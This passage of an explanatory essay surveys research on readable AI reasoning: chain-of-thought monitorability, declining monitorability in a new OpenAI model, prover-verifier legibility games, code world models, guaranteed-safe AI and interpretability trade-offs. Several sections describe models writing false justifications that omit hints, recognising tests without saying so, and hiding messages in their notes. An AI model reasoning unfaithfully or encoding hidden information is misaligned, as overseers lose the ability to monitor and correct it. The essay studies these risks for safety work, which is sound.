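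Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies copied and extended the technique, models might eventually do all their reasoning where people couldn't see it.

### Training for solutions that people can check

Reasoning can also become unreadable while a model still writes every step in words. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

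Something similar may be happening in commercial models. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026), OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research examined reasoning models that used words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" far more often than normal. The words often had several meanings and were hard to interpret. A model can therefore use English tokens without using the concepts English speakers associate with them.

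Kirchner and colleagues tried to prevent this with a game between two models. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely each one is to be correct. In half the cases, they ask the prover to be helpful and reward it for solutions that are correct and convincing. In the other half, they ask it to be "sneaky" and reward it for solutions that are wrong but convincing. They then train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, and repeat the process.

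The game aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game, which real networks can only approximate, has a stable outcome exactly when both properties are achievable.

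In the experiments, finding wrong solutions that the verifier would accept took more and more training. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people became faster and better at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the model before training, and more of them were correct.

The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model that Kirchner and colleagues had rewarded only for correct answers. They call the difference a "legibility tax". Some of it may come from the method rather than from legibility, because the helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different prompts. The researchers suspect that sharing a network is why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

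The size of the verifier also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Since a legible solution is one that a less capable reader can check, how much must be given up for legibility depends partly on the choice of reader.

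Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explanation. A legible solution lets people check whether the answer is right, even if the model found it some other way. They therefore suggest that a model could reason in any form and then write a separate proof for people. This might avoid the legibility tax for mathematics, where a valid proof is enough. It wouldn't help someone who wants to know why a model took an action, because the separate text may not describe the model's reasons.

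### Paying with computing power

Developers can keep more of the reasoning in writing by using a smaller model and letting it write more. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI research found that a relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power.

A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters needs 5,000 tokens to solve a problem that a model with 100 billion parameters can solve in 200. The small model does 100 trillion operations and the large one 40 trillion, so readable reasoning takes 2.5 times as much computation. A company that answers millions of requests a day would notice the difference, and its users would wait longer. But the answers would be equally good, and extra computation is easier to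 accept than a loss of accuracy.

Another option is to give a finished model a last stage of training that makes its reasoning a better guide to what it will do. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a stage that rewards high mutual information between the chain of thought and the model's output. The method needs no labels or monitor, so it avoids the danger of teaching the model to satisfy a monitor that people use to inspect it.

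The researchers tested the training on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, for instance by compressing it, and all three became easier to monitor. In models that hadn't been degraded, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. These results are encouraging, but high mutual information doesn't guarantee that words keep their ordinary meanings. If a model always wrote "marinade" before refusing a request, the word would be highly informative, but only to someone who had learned the pattern.

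### Does the text reflect the computation?

Readable reasoning is worth its drawbacks only if the text contributes to the answer. Hao and colleagues' results show that whether it does depends on the task. On GSM8k, GPT-2 answered 42.9 per cent of problems correctly with written reasoning and 16.5 per cent without it, so many of the correct answers probably depended on the text. On ProsQA, it scored 77.5 per cent with written reasoning and 76.7 per cent without it, so a reader would have had little reason to think that the written reasoning had produced the answers.

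Researchers have tested larger models by introducing something that could change their answers and checking whether their written reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

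The false arguments are unfaithful in the strict sense, because the answer didn't depend on the stated reasons. An omitted hint is harder to interpret. Suppose a note in the prompt suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The note leads the model to write several lines about Sydney's size and importance, and the model then answers "Sydney" without ever mentioning the note. If changing those lines would change the answer, the text is part of the computation even though it leaves out where the idea came from.

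Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The low percentages in Anthropic's study are therefore good evidence that written reasoning is incomplete, but weaker evidence that it has no effect on the answer.

Researchers can also compare the text with a model's activations. Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short texts, to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. The Decoder reports that the signs appeared more than 5 per cent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, and that in most of them the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the possibility. The autoencoders sometimes produce false texts, so these rates are uncertain,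 but they suggest that a model can represent something relevant to its behaviour without writing it down.

Other models do write such suspicions down. Exame reports that OpenAI checked six of its models and found these suspicions in 57 to 84 per cent of attempts at one test, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of the sessions it examined from real use of its coding tool. How much the text leaves out seems to vary with the model and the situation, so developers have to measure it again for each new system.

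### Where frontier models stand

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several leading companies and institutes, argues that reasoning in human language gives people a rare chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. It warns that this chance is fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability, which is how well people, or software working for them, can detect what a model is doing.

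Early measurements were reassuring. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same answer. The frontier models they tested at Google DeepMind did well on both. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

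OpenAI had also begun to measure controllability, which is how often a model can follow an instruction about the form of its reasoning, such as to avoid a particular word. A low score is reassuring because it suggests that the model can't easily reshape its reasoning for a reader. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) reports that a study tested more than 13 models and most scored below 10 per cent. One model repeatedly used a word it had been told to avoid, noted the mistake, and used the word four more times.

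Six months later, however, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) gives the controllability scores for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens. They were 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra.

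Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to the technical documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026). Its lower monitorability therefore isn't simply a result of writing less. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, where the model has less need to write anything down. OpenAI also reports that Astra misbehaves less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the evidence that Astra can escape notice comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try.

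OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes and finds that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. The March study had found that one kind of reinforcement learning greatly reduced controllability, so the effect probably depends on how developers train the model. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

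If that is right, developers will have to give up more capability to keep reasoning in words. Better prediction is the main aim of a language model's initial training, so they can't avoid this cause of the problem without giving up capability in general. They have more choice about architecture, but a company that rejects recurrent depth may fall behind one that adopts it. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to how well their models predict text, among other measures, and stay within them until monitoring reaches a specific milestone. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) reports that one such milestone could be a successor to monitoring the chain of thought.

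## Can a system's model of the world be written in readable terms?

A chain of thought covers one problem at a time. A system's general knowledge, such as what happens when it pushes a box or brakes on a wet road, normally stays in its weights. Developers can instead put that knowledge in an explicit world model, which predicts the result of each action, and have a separate planner use those predictions to choose what to do. The rescue robot's map was a simple world model made of facts and rules, so the robot's commander could follow corrections to it. Engineers can't write such models by hand for most tasks, so researchers have begun using AI systems to write them.

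### World models written as programs

WorldCoder is an agent that writes its world model as a Python program. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes code for the state of the world, the actions, their effects and the rewards. *Code World Model* (2026) explains that the agent then refines the program by trying things out. The planner runs the program without calling the language model again, so planning takes little compute.

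In the version of *Sokoban* described earlier, a box won't move until the player has turned on a switch. A program for that game might contain this function, written here as an illustration:

```python
def apply_action(state, action):
    new = copy(state)
    target = step(state.player, action)
    if target in state.walls:
        return new
    if target == state.box:
        beyond = step(state.box, action)
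        if beyond in state.walls or not state.switch_on:
            return new
        new.box = beyond
    new.player = target
    if target == state.switch:
        new.switch_on = True
    return new
```

Anyone who reads Python can find the rule about the switch in the condition `not state.switch_on`. If the rule is wrong, they can delete it, and every later plan will reflect the correction. The planner has no other source of predictions, so its plans must depend on the program, whereas a language model's answer may not depend on its chain of thought. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), another survey, adds that people can inspect, replay and verify such a program independently of the language model that wrote it.

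Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to board and card games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They give a language model the rules in ordinary language, along with records of play, and it writes a program that simulates the game. According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), such a program needs functions that list the legal moves, apply a move, identify whose turn it is, calculate the payoffs and determine what each player can see. For games with hidden cards, another function generates a possible history of the game that fits what a player has seen. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that explores many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, then chooses the moves.

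On a set of new board games, this combination played better than the language model choosing moves directly. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much capability is lost by making the world model readable, because only the winning system had a search method. A matched comparison would use the same search with a neural network as the world model.

*PoE-World* (2025) notes that writing a program to model the world takes less data than training a neural network, but that systems such as WorldCoder struggle beyond simple grid-based games. These systems have to find one large program that describes everything, and the number of possible programs is enormous. PoE-World instead combines many small programs, each of which covers part of how the world works. It can build a model of a complex Atari game, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, from a brief demonstration.

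The name stands for "product of programmatic experts". Each small program gives a probability to each possible outcome, and the system multiplies these probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one program gives a character an 80 per cent chance of falling and a 20 per cent chance of staying put, while another, about ladders, gives 10 and 90 per cent. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the combined model gives a fall a probability of about 31 per cent. This method can handle games that involve chance. But someone who reads only the first program would expect a fall, so readers must know which other programs apply to predict what the model will do.

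A readable program can also be wrong in a way that ordinary tests miss. Lehrach and colleagues check a program by comparing its predictions with what happens in randomly played games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced their method's advantage over direct play on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. It also found, in a controlled test built around a rare rule, that accuracy on random play does not show that a program is good enough to win with.

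If a rule applies once in every 10,000 random moves, a test of 1,000 random moves has about a 90 per cent chance of never encountering it, and a program without the rule would get a perfect score. But a planner doesn't play at random, and if the rule decides games, strong play will lead to it much more often. Someone who knows the rules could notice the omission by reading the program, which they couldn't do with a network's weights. Reading the program would help less in a field where nobody knows all the rules.

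### Checking plans against the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) would use world models in settings where a mistake in the model could kill people, rather than just lose a game. It proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, which requires three components. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

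Suppose a neural network plans a route for a self-driving car. The specification might require the probability of hitting a pedestrian to stay below one in a million. The verifier uses the world model to work out where the car and the pedestrians could be at each moment, and tries to prove that the route meets the requirement. If it can't, the car doesn't take the route. Without a world model, the verifier could check only the network's output, such as whether it ever turns the wheel too sharply, but not what happens as a result.

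Dalrymple and colleagues place possible world models on a scale:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and in how developers built the system. |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box. |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models. People test whether it gives enough probability to specific human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. |
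| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly produced with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics. |
| 5 | None. The safety specification must hold in every possible world. |

The scale ranks models by how much safety they would provide, which isn't quite the same as how readable they are. Only Level 3 requires experts to have audited the whole model. A Level 4 model could be very hard to follow, since the reason to trust it is the proof. Still, Dalrymple and colleagues say a world model should ideally be interpretable, because people need to be able to trust that it is correct.

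Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, and scientists do so for epidemics and particle physics. For more complicated systems, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write probabilistic programs, which calculate the chances of different outcomes. They expect the programs to be readable by default if the language models learned from code that people wrote. The main difficulty would be making the programs predict accurately. Deriving models from physics would be more rigorous but would take an immense amount of computation.

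### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched to develop these ideas. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple also hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

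The programme has changed a lot since then. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains why he cancelled a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the work. He thought he would probably have rejected every applicant, because he now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team into mathematical tools. Its *Safeguarded AI* page reports that it also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems controlled by software, and shifted that part of the programme towards cybersecurity.

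Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser. His successor as director, Nora Ammann, published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. According to the plan, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, for instance through secure software and hardware. By then the agency had allocated all the money for tools but still had some left for applications.

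The new plan makes AI agents the main users of the models. The plan is to store programs, specifications and proofs as data structures suited to AI agents instead of as text files, and to build separate tools for people to review them. Ammann argues that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, so people need to understand those most thoroughly. A person using such a system might therefore read its assumptions about a power grid but leave most of the proof to a checking program.

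### Theories with probabilities attached

A single world model can be wrong and still give confident predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an approach, which they credit to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that keeps many theories and gives each a probability. If T is a theory and D the data, its probability is

P(T | D) = P(D | T) · P(T) / P(D)

Suppose doctors are considering a new injection for arthritis. One theory is that the drug stays in the joint, and the other is that some of it reaches the liver. The two seem equally likely at first, but a blood test gives a result that is three times as probable if the drug stays in the joint, so the probabilities become 75 and 25 per cent. If the risk of serious harm is 1 per cent under the first theory and 20 per cent under the second, the overall risk is 5.75 per cent (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 20). A system that used only the more likely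 theory would report 1 per cent. Because the theories are statements about joints and livers, a doctor could see where the extra risk comes from and order a liver test.

There are too many possible theories to score them all, so a neural network would learn to propose theories roughly in proportion to their probability. Dalrymple and colleagues expect its estimates to approach the correct values as the network gets larger or trains for longer. The network itself would still be unreadable, so the doctor could read both theories but could not tell how the network arrived at its estimate of 25 per cent, or whether it had overlooked a third theory.

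*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. The paper suggests keeping the system's training objective independent of how the real world responds to its answers, so that training doesn't reward it for influencing people. The paper also suggests restricting it to counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen in an imagined situation. One intended use is to help researchers build more capable AI without relying on agents. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the design.

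Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping the theories readable by requiring that a system can convert them into natural language and back with little error. This isn't enough on its own, because a system could consistently express "the drug reaches the liver" as "the knee feels warm" and convert it back correctly. There would be no error, but a doctor reading the sentence would be badly misled.

### Making an agent take notes

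In March 2022, Hoagy Cunningham's post *ELK Sub – Note-taking in internal rollouts* described a design meant to prevent such private codes. Cunningham won a prize for it in the Alignment Research Center's competition on the diamond vault problem.

The agent has an internal state z, which represents its situation, and it plans by simulating how z would change after each action. During training, the developers sometimes interrupt the simulation. The agent must write its state as text, a second model called the Synonymizer rewrites the text, and the agent has to rebuild its state from the new version alone:

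z′ = decode(paraphrase(encode(z)))

The agent then continues planning from z′. Anything the text failed to convey is lost, so the agent plans better if its notes are informative. The Synonymizer keeps the meaning but changes the wording at random, which destroys any code based on word choice. Cunningham would also give the agent useful hints in ordinary language, such as descriptions of what a video will show next. The agent has to interpret words as people do to benefit from these hints. After training, it could plan normally while writing notes that tell people what it expects as it goes.

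In the diamond vault, the agent might write, "The diamond is gone and the camera shows a recording." The Synonymizer could turn this into "A thief has taken the diamond, and the video is fake." If the agent had only learned to write what a person watching the footage would believe, it would lose track of the theft every time it took notes, and would plan worse. The agent therefore has an incentive to be accurate, unlike a separately trained reporter.

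But the agent could also hide information in the meaning of its notes. It might use the colour of the thief's scarf, red or blue, to record something unrelated. The Synonymizer would preserve the colour because it is part of the meaning, and nobody could check it. The Alignment Research Center raised this objection to a family of such proposals, and pointed out that one of the details an agent could use this way is whether someone has tampered with the camera. Cunningham agrees that hidden information is the biggest flaw.

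He suggested training several agents separately and swapping their notes. The agents would all learn ordinary English from the same kind of hints, but each would probably invent a different code that was useless to the others. A month later, in *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, he developed this into a training method that penalises any passage another agent, or an earlier version of the same agent, would have been unlikely to write.

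His own later experiment weakened the case for this remedy. *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) used the bird photographs from the work on concept bottlenecks, but without the clean-up that gave every bird of a species the same labels. Joint training, which lets extra information into the concept values, reached about 70 per cent accuracy, compared with about 40 per cent for sequential training. When Cunningham replaced the concept values with the human labels, the joint networks fell to about 15 per cent, so they were clearly relying on something other than the named concepts. He then fed one joint network's concept values into the second half of another and found that accuracy hardly changed, which showed that the two networks encoded the extra information in very similar ways.

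Both networks had started from the same pretrained image model. The networks Cunningham trained from scratch didn't share a code, though they were also much less accurate. Most modern agents start from pretrained models, so the result with pretrained networks seems more relevant to them, but concept values for birds are only a rough substitute for written notes.

Some evidence suggests that text can keep its ordinary meaning with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders learn only to rebuild activations accurately, yet they produce texts that read as plausible descriptions and become more informative as training continues. These texts are sometimes false, however, and the model under study never has to use them itself.

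Notes could also limit how well the agent performs. Cunningham worries that passing information through text might lose so much detail that the agent learns a separate, cruder way of planning for when it has to use notes. Its notes would then reveal little about how it plans the rest of the time. He proposes adding a few spare symbols to the notes, which the agent would use for the most important ideas that are hard to put into words. People would then try to work out what the symbols meant. Hewitt and colleagues later proposed a similar approach with new words.

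### Does a readable model make a readable system?

The *Sokoban* program is given the positions of the player and the box. A self-driving car has to locate pedestrians from camera images, normally with a neural network. If the network misses a child behind a parked van, the world model's predictions will leave out the child, however accurate the model is. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues more generally that accurate prediction doesn't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or the execution of an action can also lead to unsafe decisions.

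Ammann's plan includes comparing new observations with the model's predictions while the system is running. This would catch many failures of perception, such as one that makes a child seem to appear from nowhere. It would be less useful if someone had tampered with the sensors. In the diamond vault, a doctored camera produces exactly the images that a model of an undisturbed vault predicts.

The planner may be hard to understand even when the world model is simple. The rules of chess fit on a page, but grandmasters failed to find many of AlphaZero's moves. A readable world model lets people check what a plan is expected to do, but they may still not understand why the system chose it.

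Dalrymple and colleagues reply that people don't need to understand the planner. If the verifier can prove that a plan meets the safety specification, the guarantee holds even if the rest of the system is a black box. This is a good answer for safety if the model and the specification are right. But the specification has a similar problem with perception. Terms such as "harm" are hard to define in logic, and one option Dalrymple and colleagues list is to let neural networks connect them to the physical world. The proof would then depend on networks that nobody can read. The proof also wouldn't help someone who wants to learn from the system or challenge its reasons.

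### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Much of what people know is also hard to state as rules. A radiologist can recognise a bone spur but may not be able to say exactly which patterns of grey make it one. ARIA's programme has had to collect some of its knowledge by asking people. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. Ammann lists tacit knowledge, and knowledge spread across several people, among the problems new tools should address.

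Human behaviour is probably the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, and accept that developers may sometimes have to choose between the two. They propose describing what people might do instead of predicting what they will do. A pedestrian who walks at up to 1.5 metres a second could be anywhere within 3 metres after two seconds, and the verifier can require the car to be safe wherever the pedestrian goes. This limit on the pedestrian's movement is easy to read and almost always true. But after 20 seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere within 30 metres, so a car that had to prove its safety that far ahead might be unable to move at all.

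Even if the world is too complicated to model accurately, Dalrymple and colleagues argue, a safety guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000, so the guarantee weakens quickly over long periods. Someone still has to estimate ε, which is hardest in unfamiliar situations.

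They also argue that an AI would need to carry out complicated plans reliably to seriously endanger humanity, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This makes it likely that an accurate model can exist, but not that people could read it, since it might exist only in the dangerous system's weights.

Their more persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model lets people see them. Developers can also model some parts of a system more rigorously than others. A car's model might describe the brakes precisely but pedestrians only loosely, and the verifier would then have to assume the worst about how pedestrians behave.

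## Must a constraint to human concepts lower performance?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a readable model of human behaviour may have to be less accurate than an unreadable one. Many researchers assume this is true of AI in general. Results for particular designs can't settle the question, because they range from no loss of accuracy on knee X-rays to at least a hundredfold increase in compute for sparse transformers, and each depends on the engineering as well as the constraint. Statistical theory is more general, and it predicts a loss under some conditions and a gain under others.

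### DARPA's chart

An influential version of the assumption comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) introduced the agency's explainable AI programme to prospective applicants. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) reproduces a chart from DARPA's presentation that suggests an inherent trade-off between explainability and performance. The chart, which is an illustration rather than a plot of measurements, places deep learning at the accurate but opaque end. Decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions, are at the explainable but less accurate end.

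DARPA hoped to improve the trade-off. On its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, it promised future developers a range of options across the "performance-versus-explainability trade space". A similarly titled review by other researchers, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), has its own tentative version of the chart but warns that more complex models aren't necessarily more accurate.

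In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues listed restricting a system to human-intelligible concepts as one way to make it easier to scrutinise. They wrote that uninterpretable designs may score higher or take less time to develop, but called these advantages "putative" and weighed them against the added safety risk.

### When the named concepts leave something out

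Let X be the input, Y the right answer and C the values of the named concepts, which X determines. A system that predicts from C alone loses nothing if X reveals nothing more about Y once C is known. The conditional mutual information measures how much more X reveals:

I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X)

H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains when you know C, and also the lowest average log loss that any predictor can achieve from C. So if I(Y; X | C) is greater than zero, predicting from the concepts rather than from X raises the lowest achievable loss by exactly that amount, and more data or computing power won't remove the difference.

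Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 400 knees, and the only relevant features are bone spurs and a faint texture that has no name.

| What the X-ray shows | Arthritis | No arthritis |
|---|---|---|
| Spur and texture | 90 | 10 |
| Spur only | 70 | 30 |
| Texture only | 60 | 40 |
| Neither | 10 | 90 |

A network whose only concept is "bone spur" does best by predicting arthritis whenever there is a spur. It is wrong about 40 of the knees with spurs and 70 of those without, an error rate of 27.5 per cent. A network that can also use the texture predicts arthritis for the 100 knees with the texture but no spur as well. It is wrong about 40 of these instead of 60, which reduces the error rate to 22.5 per cent. Here I(Y; X | C) is about 0.13 bits, so using only the spur concept adds 0.09 to a loss measured with natural logarithms.

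The texture also matters for knees with spurs, where it raises the chance of arthritis from 70 to 90 per cent. But the best yes-or-no answer is "arthritis" in both cases, so ignoring the texture causes no extra mistakes. The extra information always improves the best achievable probabilities, but it reduces the number of wrong answers only if it sometimes changes which answer is best. A benchmark that counts right answers can therefore understate how much a constraint lowers performance.

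This argument is a proof, but it assumes a fixed list of concepts. If radiologists named the texture and added it to the list, the loss would disappear. The Sudoku test had no loss to begin with, because its concepts completely determine the answer. The argument is also weaker for systems that can write in ordinary language, since a long enough description could record every pixel. The limit is then how much people are willing to read. Leakage can also remove the loss, but only because the system no longer predicts from C alone.

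Dziugaite and colleagues give a more general version that also covers structural constraints. They leave interpretability undefined and suppose that people judge some subset H_I of a set of models H to be interpretable. Every model in H_I is also in H, so the best model in H must be at least as accurate as the best in H_I. Restricting the choice to H_I therefore can't raise the best achievable accuracy, but the argument doesn't show that it lowers it.

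### When a constraint helps a system learn

Training may not find the best model in the set it is allowed to choose from. Dziugaite and colleagues divide the error of the model it does find into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. The estimation error is the extra error that arises because a limited sample led training to a worse one. A constraint to human concepts makes the set smaller. This can't reduce the approximation error, but it can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer bad models that happen to fit the sample.

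In their analysis, the estimation error has an upper limit roughly proportional to √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of models is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of examples that models in the set can label in every possible way.

Suppose the best unconstrained model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the best constrained one 8 per cent. With 500 examples, limited data adds 10 points to the unconstrained model's error but only 4 to the constrained model's. If both additions shrink with the square root of the amount of data, the totals change as follows:

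| Training examples | Unconstrained error | Constrained error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 + 10 = 15% | 8 + 4 = 12% |
| 2,000 | 5 + 5 = 10% | 8 + 2 = 10% |
| 50,000 | 5 + 1 = 6% | 8 + 0.4 = 8.4% |

The constraint improves performance below 2,000 examples and lowers it above that. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a later survey, similarly states that more complex models can be more accurate when the true relationship is complex and there is enough varied data to learn it.

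Developers seldom know where the crossover is. The formula gives only an upper limit on the estimation error, and Dziugaite and colleagues note that the trained model may generalise much better than the worst case. Large neural networks often do, so a constraint may have less estimation error to remove than the theory allows. The constraint's advantage can also disappear sooner than the table shows if the unconstrained set contains a nearly perfect model, because that set's estimation error can then shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m.

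The concept bottleneck model for knees needed less data than the ordinary network, which fits this argument. However, this advantage may have come from its extra concept labels rather than from the constraint.

### When a readable model is hard to find

A constraint can also make training slower, even if the best model satisfies it. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example. Suppose the true rule for a diagnosis consists of three alternatives, each a list of yes-or-no conditions, such as "(spur and narrow gap) or (swelling and stiffness) or (calcification and pain)". People can read this rule easily, but no efficient method can reliably learn such rules in this form unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

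An efficient method exists if the answer can take another form. The three alternatives above are equivalent to eight shorter statements that must all be true, such as "spur or swelling or calcification" and "spur or swelling or pain". A program can treat each possible statement of this kind as a single variable and quickly find a set of statements that fits the data. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are (2 × 20)³, or 64,000, such variables, and the result may be far too long to read.

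The readable form needs fewer examples, because the number that guarantees success grows in proportion to n, the number of features, while for the long form it grows in proportion to n³. Requiring the readable form here saves data but takes more computing.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with real data. Across 216 datasets and 16 interpretable methods, the methods explicitly designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". The extra time matters little for a hospital that trains one small model, but it could matter a great deal for a language model.

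### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who opposes the use of opaque models for high-stakes decisions, argues that people usually don't have to give up accuracy. On many problems, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If h* is the most accurate model in H, L(h) is the error of model h, and θ is a small tolerance such as one percentage point, the set is

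{h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + θ}

The larger a Rashomon set is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. Suppose one model in 1,000 is readable, and readable models are as likely as any others to be accurate. A set of 10,000 models would then contain about ten readable ones, while a set of 50 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of containing any.

The argument depends on that second assumption. It is plausible when the outcome is partly a matter of chance, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within a month, because even the best model can't do much better than many simpler ones. It is implausible for recognising a face from raw pixels, where no short formula is nearly as accurate as the best model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, remarks on how many real datasets have simple, accurate models, but doesn't claim that all do. According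 to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy arises when no interpretable model belongs to the set of accurate ones. The size of the trade-off is then the accuracy people give up by choosing an interpretable model anyway.

Rudin's argument also concerns simple models, which, like sparse networks, need not use human concepts.

### Comparisons on tabular data

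Most of the evidence that readable models can match opaque ones comes from tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a named quantity, such as age or blood pressure. The leading readable competitors are generalised additive models, or GAMs:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In a generalized additive model (GAM), each variable has a curve that people can plot, such as one showing how the predicted risk of a disease changes with age. To explain a prediction, you read one value from each curve and add them up. A basic GAM can't represent an effect that reverses depending on another variable. If patients recover on either of two drugs but not on both or neither, no sum of two separate effects will predict who recovers. Some GAMs therefore include a few terms that depend on pairs of variables.

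Older comparisons found a modest gap between readable and opaque models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, beat the main transparent method's accuracy by less than 5 per cent on average.

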